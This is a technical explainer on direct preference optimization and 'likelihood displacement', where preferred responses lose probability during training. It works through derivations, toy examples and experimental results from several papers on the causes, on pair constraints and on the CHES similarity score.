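# Limiting how far preference training shifts probability between preferred and rejected responses

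## Preference training and the falling probability of preferred responses

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers start with a model that can already answer prompts, collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, and have people or other models mark which answer in each pair they prefer. They then adjust the model towards the preferred answers and away from the rejected ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is one of the simplest and most popular ways to do this. During DPO training, the rejected answer becomes less probable, as intended, but the preferred answer often becomes less probable too.

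Several researchers have responded by limiting how far the two probabilities may move from their starting values. Judging those limits takes some mathematics, most of which comes from the method that DPO replaced.

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a response of a few hundred tokens this product is tiny, so researchers work with its natural logarithm, measured in nats. When the log-probability falls by one nat, the response has about 37% of its earlier probability. Below, $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)$ is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts.

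### The objective that DPO inherits

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual RLHF pipeline. Developers fine-tune a model on good demonstrations, sample pairs of responses from it and ask people to compare them. From the comparisons they fit a reward model, which gives any response a score $r(x,y)$. Reinforcement learning then raises the expected score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model:

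$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\rm ref})$ over responses that the model in training produces. It equals zero when the two models' distributions are identical and is positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, training could move the model toward responses on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or narrow its output to a few high-scoring answers.

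To get scores out of comparisons, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\,|\,x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, people choose each half the time. If one response's reward is higher by 1, people choose it about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. These probabilities depend only on the difference in rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them, so comparison data can't determine the rewards' absolute level.

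### From the RLHF solution to the DPO loss

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, and DPO rests on it. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big]$$

The reward term can move inside the logarithm, where the denominator becomes $\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. These quantities do not sum to one over all responses, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes them so:

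$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

For each prompt, the expression to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the solution. It is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 3, and let $\beta=1$. Multiplying each reference probability by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ gives 0.50, 0.82 and 4.02, which add up to $Z=5.33$. Dividing these values by $Z$ gives the best model's probabilities, which are 0.09 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.75 for C.

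With three responses the sum is easy. With a real language model it runs over every possible text, and even an estimate is expensive. Rafailov and colleagues get around it by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so their rewards contain the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which cancels when we subtract one from the other. In the toy case, the logarithm of new over old probability is −1.67 for A and −0.67 for B. The gap is 1, equal to the difference in their rewards, and we can compute it without knowing that $Z$ is 5.33.

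The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model in training and chooses its parameters so that the recorded preferences become as likely as possible. With $y_w$ for the preferred and $y_l$ for the rejected response, this gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm DPO}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

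DPO needs no separate reward model and does not sample new responses during training. In the original tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as RLHF with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. When GPT-4 compared model summaries of forum posts with human-written ones, it preferred DPO's summaries about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. Adoption took a few months. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that many groups were then struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that it took until about the autumn of 2023 to find the right data and settings for DPO. Models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 followed, along with a wave of research on DPO variants.

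### Four quantities for one pair

Everything that the DPO loss registers about a pair comes from two numbers. The *log-ratio* of a response is $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)\big)$, the number of nats it has gained or lost since the start. From the two log-ratios come the other quantities:

- the *implicit reward* of a response is $\beta$ times its log-ratio, and DPO treats it as the response's reward;
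- the *margin* is the preferred response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's log-ratio;
- the *pair sum* is the two log-ratios added together, and it is negative when the pair has lost probability on a log scale.

The DPO loss for one pair is then $-\log\sigma(\beta\times\text{margin})$. The pair sum does not appear in it.

The table uses real numbers from a small training run in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). The run used GPT-2 Medium, an old and small language model, and 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations with preference labels. The paper gives the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses averaged over the 100 pairs, and the table treats these averages as if they belonged to one pair. It also uses the values at epoch 1 (an epoch is one pass over the data) for the reference model, which is only approximately right,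 and sets $\beta$ to 0.1, a common choice.

| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 100 | Epoch 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, preferred | −247.2 | −280.5 | −308.3 |
| Log-probability, rejected | −258.9 | −334.5 | −436.9 |
| Log-ratio, preferred | 0 | −33.3 | −61.1 |
| Log-ratio, rejected | 0 | −75.6 | −178.0 |
| Implicit reward, preferred | 0 | −3.33 | −6.11 |
| Implicit reward, rejected | 0 | −7.56 | −17.80 |
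| Margin | 0 | 42.3 | 116.9 |
| Pair sum | 0 | −108.9 | −239.1 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.014 | 0.000008 |

At epoch 100, for example, the preferred response's log-ratio is −280.5 − (−247.2) = −33.3, and the rejected response's is −75.6. The margin is therefore 42.3 and the pair sum is −108.9. The preferred response is now roughly 300 trillion times less probable than at the start. Training still went very well as measured by the loss, because the rejected response's probability fell even faster.

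Neither implicit reward is positive, even though people preferred one of the responses. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt lead to the same preferences and the same best model, so DPO can leave out the $Z(x)$ term. The remaining reward is zero when a response is as probable as it was under the reference model. A negative implicit reward therefore means that the response has become less probable, and does not by itself show whether the response is good.

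The result is still surprising given how DPO updates the model. Each gradient step pushes up the log-probability of the preferred response and pushes down that of the rejected one, with equal weight. That weight is proportional to $\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$, where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. The sigmoid term starts at one half and shrinks as the model learns to order the pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues described the update as raising the likelihood of preferred responses and lowering that of rejected ones, which is the natural reading of the gradient.

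### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave the side effect its name, likelihood displacement, and a definition. Let $\theta_{\rm init}$ and $\theta_{\rm fin}$ be the model's parameters before and after training on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and suppose that the loss is lower after training than before. Displacement has occurred if

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\pi_{\theta_{\rm fin}}(y_w|x)\;<\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\pi_{\theta_{\rm init}}(y_w|x)$$

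The average log-probability of preferred responses fell while the loss improved. For a single pair, displacement means that the log-probability of the preferred response fell while the loss on that pair improved.

The definition mentions only the preferred response, while other authors describe the probability of both responses falling. The two descriptions agree for a single pair trained from the reference model. If the loss has improved, the margin is positive, so the rejected response's log-ratio is lower than the preferred response's. If the preferred response has lost probability, the rejected response's log-probability must therefore have fallen by more.

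A negative pair sum is weaker evidence of displacement. Suppose the preferred response gains 1 nat and the rejected one loses 5. The pair sum is −4, even though the preferred response has become more likely. *C2-DPO*'s own evidence of falling probabilities (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) is a plot of the pair sum dropping steeply during DPO training. That plot is consistent with displacement, but also with a run in which only the rejected responses became less likely.

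Beyond that plot, *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven earlier papers reporting that DPO lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses. *ACPO* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that take images as well as text. Under standard DPO, the implicit reward of preferred responses rose briefly and then declined markedly after step 1000, while that of rejected responses also fell. But Razin and colleagues found subsets of a standard preference dataset on which DPO raised the probability of preferred responses, as intended.

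The probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one, so when the preferred response loses probability, other responses gain it. Whether this is a problem depends on which responses gain. Razin and colleagues call displacement *benign* if those responses are as good as the preferred one, for instance because they say the same thing in other words, and *catastrophic* if they are substantially worse, for instance because they say the opposite.

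The toy case above shows how a fall in the preferred response's probability can be harmless. Suppose the dataset contains the pair A and B, with B preferred. In the exact RLHF solution, A drops from 0.5 to 0.09 and B drops from 0.3 to 0.15. The model improves because the lost probability goes to C, which is better than both but isn't in the dataset. A dataset holds only a couple of the many possible responses to each prompt, so better ones will often exist. DPO won't necessarily find them, since the comparison of A with B contains no information about C. In mathematics, few responses to a problem are correct, so almost any displacement from a correct solution is catastrophic, as Razin and colleagues point out. They also acknowledge that DPO has worked well for general instruction following, which suggests that displacement there is often benign.

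### One prompt, one token

Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, training on many examples at once, multi-token responses, or the fine-tuning that precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues tested these explanations by training on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses.

The prompts came from Persona, a dataset of statements that a model must agree or disagree with. The team used 1,000 statements about whether the ends justify the means, and each prompt asked whether the statement was something the model would say. They first fine-tuned three models, OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, for one pass over the prompts, with answers such as No or Never for statements that endorse the idea and Yes or Sure for the rest. Then they picked one prompt at random and ran 100 steps of DPO on a pair of tokens, with $\beta$ at 0.1. They did this ten times for each pair and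 kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step, so that unstable training could not explain the results.

The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over runs, and the notable tokens with a different meaning whose probability rose as the preferred token's fell.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Fall in preferred token | Gainers with a different meaning |
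|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.69 (0.96 to 0.27) | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.84 (0.85 to 0.01) | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.22 (0.99 to 0.77) | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.21 (0.65 to 0.44) | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.96 (0.99 to 0.03) | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.59 (0.98 to 0.39) | Maybe, No, Never |

The falls range from 0.21 to 0.96. In every row, harmless variants of the preferred token also gained probability, such as "yes" in lower case or "Yes" with a space in front, which a model treats as separate tokens. Tokens with a different meaning appear only where the preferred and rejected tokens resemble each other. The most striking case is OLMo-1B trained to prefer No over Never, which both express disagreement. After five steps, Yes had gained 0.40 in probability on average, and it was among the three fastest-rising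 tokens in all eight runs that the team kept.

The probability of preferred responses also fell in models that had skipped the initial fine-tuning, by between 0.10 and 0.99. With IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin, it fell by between 0.01 and 0.87.

The step-by-step results in the appendix make these findings less alarming. Each reported fall is the largest between any two points in training, and the preferred token's probability usually rose before it fell. In four of the six rows, it was higher on average at step 100 than at the start; for Gemma-2B with No preferred over Never, it was up by 0.84. The paper defines displacement by comparing the start of training with the end, so those four rows show none. The rise of Yes in OLMo-1B was also brief. By step 25, the token that had gained most was "no" in lower case with a leading space, up 0.90, and Yes was no longer in the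 top three. For Llama-3-8B, the gains of Maybe, No and Never at step 5 each came from only one of five runs.

The experiment still shows that training on one prompt with one-token responses can strip a preferred token of nearly all its probability and sharply raise the probability of an opposite answer. Large datasets and long responses may make displacement worse, but they are not necessary for it. Better evidence of lasting harm comes from the same paper's refusal-training experiment, in which models trained to refuse unsafe requests came to refuse fewer of them.

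### What a constraint on the pair is meant to do

According to *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), DPO optimises the relative margin and does not directly constrain the absolute likelihoods. A pair constraint holds some total of the two probabilities at its reference value. In C2-DPO, Asadi and colleagues apply an increasing function, such as the logarithm, to each probability and require the sum to be the same under the trained and reference models. The reference sum is fixed, so one response can rise only if the other falls. Since the DPO loss favours a positive margin, the preferred response should end above its reference probability and the rejected one below. With the logarithm, the two log-ratios must sum to zero. In the GPT-2 example at epoch 100, the same margin of 42.3 would then require log-ratios of +21.15 and −21.15 instead of −33.3 and −75.6, and the DPO loss would be identical. *Normalized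 Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a penalty for the same purpose, designed to conserve the pair's total probability. Such constraints act only on the two responses in the dataset. They limit benign displacement as much as catastrophic displacement, and they do not determine which other responses gain or lose probability.

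## Why the DPO loss does not fix the two probabilities

The DPO loss for a pair depends only on the margin, so changing both log-ratios by the same amount leaves it unchanged. The loss therefore allows both probabilities to fall or both to rise, and it does not explain why they so often fall. Asadi and colleagues look for an explanation in the objective from which the loss can be derived. The evidence better supports the explanation from Razin and colleagues, which is based on how gradient descent changes a model's internal representations.

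### DPO as classification

A pair of responses poses a small classification problem: which of the two is the preferred one? The implicit rewards supply an answer. Exponentiating each of them and dividing by the total gives two probabilities that sum to one. Writing $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ for each response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, the probability that the preferred response is the better one comes out as

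$$p_\theta^w=\frac{\rho_w^{\beta}}{\rho_w^{\beta}+\rho_l^{\beta}}=\sigma(\beta\times\text{margin})$$

$p_\theta^w$ is the probability that the preferred response wins the comparison, not the probability of generating either response. It can be close to 1 even when the model almost never produces the preferred response.

Training compares these probabilities with a label, as in any classification problem. A hard label, $(p^w,p^l)=(1,0)$, gives all the weight to the preferred response. A soft label, such as $(0.9,0.1)$, gives some weight to the rejected response too. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, $-p^w\log p_\theta^w-p^l\log p_\theta^l$. With a hard label, the second term disappears and the first is $-\log\sigma(\beta\times\text{margin})$, which is the DPO loss.

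Asadi and colleagues show that several variants of DPO fit the same scheme but use different labels or a different loss. Conservative DPO allows for mistakes in the data by using the soft label $(1-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$. IPO uses a soft label of about $(0.62, 0.38)$ and penalises the squared difference between the model's log-odds and the label's. Reward-aware preference optimization (RPO) computes a separate soft label for each pair from scores $s_w$ and $s_l$, such as ratings. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) also starts from scores, taken from a reward model, but uses a squared loss.

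The table gives the margin at which each loss reaches its minimum. The last column uses $\beta = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a score difference of 1.

| Method | Label for the preferred response | Margin at the minimum | Example, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | unbounded | unbounded |
| Conservative DPO | $1-\varepsilon$ | $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ | 22 |
| IPO | $\sigma(1/2)$ | $\frac{1}{2\beta}$ | 5 |
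| RPO | $\sigma(s_w-s_l)$ | $\frac{1}{\beta}(s_w-s_l)$ | 10 |
| Distilled DPO | $\sigma(s_w-s_l)$ | $\frac{1}{\beta}(s_w-s_l)$ | 10 |

The methods disagree about how large the margin should be. None of them specifies anything except the margin.

### One equation for two unknowns

Suppose the label is $(1-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$ and training matches it exactly. Then $(\rho_w/\rho_l)^\beta$ must equal $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$. Solving for the probability of the preferred response gives

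$$\pi_\theta(y_w|x)=\eta\,\pi_\theta(y_l|x),\qquad \eta=\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l|x)}$$

This is one equation in two unknowns. On a graph with the two probabilities as axes, the solutions form a straight line that runs towards the origin, where both are zero.

Asadi and colleagues illustrate the line with $\varepsilon=1/11$, $\beta=1$ and reference probabilities of 0.02 for the preferred response and 0.01 for the rejected one. The label's odds are then 10 to 1 and the reference ratio is 2, so $\eta=20$. Any pair of probabilities in which the first is 20 times the second will do, as long as they sum to no more than one:

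| Preferred | Rejected | Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Pair sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 3.00 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 3.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1.61 | −0.69 | 2.30 | 0.92 |
| 0.004 | 0.0002 | −1.61 | −3.91 | 2.30 | −5.52 |

The loss is the same in every row. In the first row, both responses have become more probable. The second row is the outcome most people would expect from preference training. In the third row, the preferred response has lost four fifths of its probability.

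The second example in the 2025 preprint contains a slip that the June revision did not correct. It gives the low pair as 0.001 and 0.0002. Their ratio is 5, so they don't lie on the line, and the classifier would favour the preferred response with a probability of 71% instead of the 91% the label requires. Changing 0.001 to 0.004 corrects the example, and the argument is still valid.

The preprint describes points on the line as having zero loss, which is true of a squared loss. Cross-entropy with a soft label has a positive minimum, 0.305 in this example, but the same points attain it. The example also uses $\beta=1$, which keeps the required probability ratio small. At the more common value of 0.1, the same label would require the preferred response to be 20 billion times as probable as the rejected one.

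The fact that probabilities sum to one supplies the missing equation only if the comparisons cover every possible response. Take the toy case from the derivation of DPO, in which responses A, B and C have reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 3, and $\beta=1$. The RLHF solution was 0.09, 0.15 and 0.75. Suppose the dataset compares only A with B, and its labels reflect the true reward gap of 1. The RLHF solution satisfies the resulting equation, but so do the probabilities 0.30, 0.49 and 0.21, which barely raise the probability of C, the best response. If the dataset also compared B with C, only the RLHF solution would remain. A real dataset contains only a handful of the possible responses, so the sum over all of them barely constrains the probabilities of the two in a pair.

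### Hard labels and degenerate optima

Ordinary DPO has a further problem because it uses hard labels. Its loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. The preferred response's probability can't exceed 1, which limits its log-ratio, so the margin can grow without bound only if the rejected response's probability goes to zero. The preferred response's probability may go to 1 or settle at a value between 0 and 1. It may also go to zero, provided that the rejected response's probability shrinks much faster.

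Fisch and colleagues show that the optima of DPO include degenerate models of this last sort. For example, with the reference probabilities still at 0.02 and 0.01 and $\beta$ set to 0.1, a model could give the preferred response a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the rejected response a probability of $10^{-100}$, and produce text outside the dataset the rest of the time. Its margin would be about 216 nats and its DPO loss less than one billionth, whether that other text was a better answer or gibberish.

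The KL penalty in RLHF would be large for the gibberish, because the reference model gives it almost no probability. In DPO, $\beta$ only changes how quickly the loss falls as the margin grows, and for every positive $\beta$ the loss is lowest at an infinite margin.

If people would choose a response only 73% of the time, a dataset with one judgement per pair still gives it a hard label of 100%. Distillation from a reward model replaces that label with a finite target, which removes the incentive to push the margin to infinity. For a single pair, the target still specifies only the difference between the two log-probabilities, so there remains a line of solutions along which both rise or fall by the same amount.

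Developers usually stop DPO after a few passes over the data, long before training reaches any of these limits. The loss does not rule out the degenerate optima, but that is no reason to expect a training run to move toward them.

### A penalty that covers only in-sample responses

Asadi and colleagues propose such a reason. They begin with an objective that resembles RLHF but has a weaker penalty. Let $S_x$ be the set of responses in the dataset for prompt $x$, the in-sample responses. The objective is

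$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\sum_{y\in S_x}\pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}\Big]$$

In RLHF, the sum that penalizes drift from the reference model runs over all responses. Here it covers only responses in the dataset, so drift on other responses is not penalized. Asadi and colleagues prove in two lemmas that this problem leads to the DPO loss and that, under a fairly mild condition, its optimum lowers the probability of responses in the dataset.

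Both follow from a single observation. Fix a prompt and increase the probability of one in-sample response slightly. The objective changes at the rate

$$r(x,y)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}+1\Big)$$

For an unseen response, the rate is $r(x,y)$. At the optimum, all responses with positive probability must have the same rate. Otherwise, moving a little probability from a lower-rate response to a higher-rate one would improve the objective.

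For the first lemma, set the rates of two in-sample responses equal. The two "+1" terms cancel, which leaves

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l|x)}$$

This is the relation that Rafailov and colleagues obtained from full RLHF, and the DPO loss follows from it in the same way.

For the second lemma, let $\hat r$ be the highest reward of any unseen response, and suppose that no in-sample response has a higher reward. The best unseen response must then have positive probability. If it had none, the in-sample responses would share all the probability, and at least one of them would be no less likely than under the reference model. Its rate would be at most $r-\beta$, which is below $\hat r$, so moving probability to the unseen response would help. Setting an in-sample response's rate equal to $\hat r$ now gives

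$$\pi(y|x)=\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\hat r)/\beta-1}\;\le\;\frac{1}{e}\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)$$

Every in-sample response, preferred or rejected, ends with at most 37% of its reference probability.

The factor $1/e$ comes from the truncated penalty. A KL divergence over all responses is never negative, but individual terms can be. The term $\pi\log(\pi/\pi_{\rm ref})$ is negative when $\pi$ is below $\pi_{\rm ref}$, and it is lowest at $\pi_{\rm ref}/e$. Lowering an in-sample response's probability to that level therefore reduces the penalty. With a full KL divergence, the terms for the responses that gain the lost probability increase the penalty by more than this reduction. The truncated penalty skips unseen responses, so it omits this increase when they gain the probability.

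The lemma's condition is easy to meet, since almost every prompt has an unseen response at least as good as the two in the dataset. More generally, a response in the dataset can gain probability at this optimum only if its reward exceeds that of the best unseen response by more than $\beta$.

### What the second derivation can explain

The in-sample objective and the RLHF objective lead to the same DPO loss, but their optima can move the preferred response's probability in opposite directions. In the toy case, lowering C's reward from 3 to 1 makes C exactly as good as B. The dataset compares A with B, and C is unseen.

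| | A | B | C | Margin of B over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Optimum with the full KL penalty | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Optimum with the in-sample penalty | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.82 | 1 |

Under full RLHF, the probability of the preferred response B rises from 0.30 to 0.44. Under the in-sample objective, it falls to 0.11, and C gets most of the probability even though it is no better than B. Both solutions have a DPO loss of 0.313 and lie on the same line of solutions.

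Gradient descent uses only the loss and its gradient, and these are identical whichever derivation one starts from. A property that holds at the optimum of one parent objective but not at that of the other can't determine where on the line a training run ends. Further parents exist too. Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization*, derive DPO from a problem of Gaussian estimation, partly because the original derivation runs into trouble once training constrains what the model can learn. (Replacing the KL divergence in the objective, as *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* does, is a different matter, since it can change the loss itself.)

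Asadi and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty by listing their focus on optimal solutions as a major simplification, since gradient descent generally finds only a local optimum in practice. But the problem would remain even if gradient descent always reached the lowest possible loss, because a line of models can share that loss.

The in-sample account also doesn't explain why DPO raises the probability of preferred responses on some subsets of an ordinary dataset and lowers it on others, as Razin and colleagues found. If the account's optimum described what DPO does, preferred responses should lose probability on almost any dataset, because the condition of the second lemma holds almost everywhere.

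The derivation shows only that the DPO loss is as compatible with an objective that leaves unseen responses unprotected as it is with RLHF, because the loss has no term for those responses. This makes displacement possible, but its cause must lie in the model that DPO trains.

### How shared parameters can lower both probabilities

Consider a hypothetical model that has a separate adjustable score for every complete response and uses a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. A DPO step raises the preferred response's score by a small amount $g$ and lowers the rejected response's score by the same amount. To first order, the preferred response's log-probability changes by $g(1-\pi_w+\pi_l)$, where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the current probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. This change is never negative, so displacement could not occur. Long responses have tiny probabilities,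 so their two log-ratios would move by almost equal and opposite amounts, and the pair sum would stay close to zero without any constraint.

A language model scores a response one token at a time. At each step, it computes a *hidden embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. It also stores another list, an *unembedding*, for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product of the two lists, which is large when they point in similar directions. Changing the hidden embedding to favour one token therefore also changes the scores of all the others.

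Razin and colleagues analyse what this sharing does during training. They treat the hidden embeddings as if gradient descent could adjust them directly, a common simplification in theoretical work, and take the limit of very small training steps. Consider one prompt with a preferred token $y^+$ and a rejected token $y^-$, whose unembeddings are $W_{y^+}$ and $W_{y^-}$. Increasing the margin moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$. They prove that the preferred token's log-probability falls faster, or rises more slowly, the larger this quantity is:

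$$\langle W_{y^+},W_{y^-}\rangle+\sum_{z\neq y^+,y^-}\pi_\theta(z|x)\,\langle W_z,\;W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product. The first term is large when the preferred and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings. The second is large when the unembeddings of other likely tokens point in the direction the hidden embedding is moving.

An invented example shows how this can favour an opposite answer. Suppose each answer's unembedding is a list of two numbers, the first standing roughly for disagreement and the second for emphasis. No is (2, 0), Never is (3, 1) and Yes is (−2, 0). Training the model to prefer No over Never moves the hidden embedding in the direction (2, 0) − (3, 1) = (−1, −1), which reduces both emphasis and disagreement. Suppose the model starts with probabilities of 0.85 for No, 0.05 for Never and 0.10 for Yes. Adding 0.1 times this vector to the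 hidden embedding, with the unembeddings unchanged, increases the log-probability margin of No over Never, as the loss requires, but No drops to 0.82 and Never to 0.04, while Yes rises to 0.14.

Training also changes the unembeddings, and this part of the update raises the preferred token's probability, as in the case of separate scores above. Displacement happens when the effect through the hidden embedding is stronger than this one.

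A second theorem describes which other tokens gain probability. The log-probability of each token $z$ other than $y^+$ and $y^-$ changes in proportion to $\langle W_z,W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle$, apart from a term that is the same for all $z$. When the preferred and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings, subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share, so the difference can have little to do with the preferred token. Razin and colleagues find that this often happens in their models. Since directions in embedding space tend to correspond to aspects of meaning, this would explain the rise of Yes in OLMo-1B.

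The analysis also explains why IPO gives similar results. For a single pair, all losses that depend only on the margin have gradients in the same direction in parameter space, differing only in magnitude. In the limit of small steps, DPO and IPO therefore follow the same path from the same starting model, but IPO stops at its target margin while DPO continues. The model's embeddings determine whether the preferred response gains or loses probability along this path.

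### The CHES score

Most responses have many tokens, and each token comes with its own hidden embedding. For these, Razin and colleagues find that displacement also depends on inner products between the hidden embeddings of the two responses, and between those of the preferred response and themselves. Each inner product has a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's predictions. In the models and datasets that they checked, most coefficients were positive. Setting all of them to one gives a score that is easy to compute, the *centered hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES:

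$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y^+,y^-)=\Big\langle\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|}h_{x,y^+_{<k}},\ \sum_{k'=1}^{|y^-|}h_{x,y^-_{<k'}}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|}h_{x,y^+_{<k}}\Big\|^2$$

Here $h_{x,y_{<k}}$ is the hidden embedding after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the response, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The formula adds up the hidden embeddings of each response, takes the inner product of the two totals, and subtracts the squared norm of the preferred response's total. A higher score should mean more displacement. Computing the score for a dataset takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

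To test the prediction, the team scored every pair in the UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm preference datasets with OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. From each ranking they took five subsets of 512 pairs: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They ran DPO separately on each subset and measured the average change in the log-probability of its preferred responses, over three runs.

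On UltraFeedback, the subsets ranked exactly as predicted in every model, with less favorable changes in the preferred responses' probability at higher CHES percentiles. The highest-scoring pairs produced severe displacement, while the preferred responses in the lowest-scoring pairs became more probable. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO.

Two other measures of similarity failed to predict which subsets would show displacement. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a sign of displacement. The other was the inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings. In almost all subsets chosen by these measures, the preferred responses gained probability, and the few losses were small. So in these short runs, displacement was concentrated in pairs that CHES could identify in advance.

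The score's name is slightly misleading because the score also depends heavily on response length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive, so each additional token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. If all hidden embeddings were the same unit vector, a preferred response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 150 would score 100 × 150 − 100² = 5,000. Swapping the two responses would give −7,500. Razin and colleagues observed that high-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response, and low-scoring pairs a longer preferred one. The experiment with five subsets does not separate the effect of length from that of similar content.

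Their refusal data provides evidence for the role of content. They ranked the pairs in it with a version of CHES that corrects for length, and pairs of two refusals, or of two answers that complied with the request, tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. Displacement occurred both when they trained on only the pairs with two refusals and when they trained on only the pairs with two compliant answers. They also tried filtering the training data by CHES in this setting.

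Other pairs in the dataset also affect a preferred response's probability. As expected, the probability falls further if the same response is also the rejected response to another prompt. But the analysis shows that additional pairs can lower it even when their responses are quite different. A score computed from each pair in isolation will miss some of these effects.

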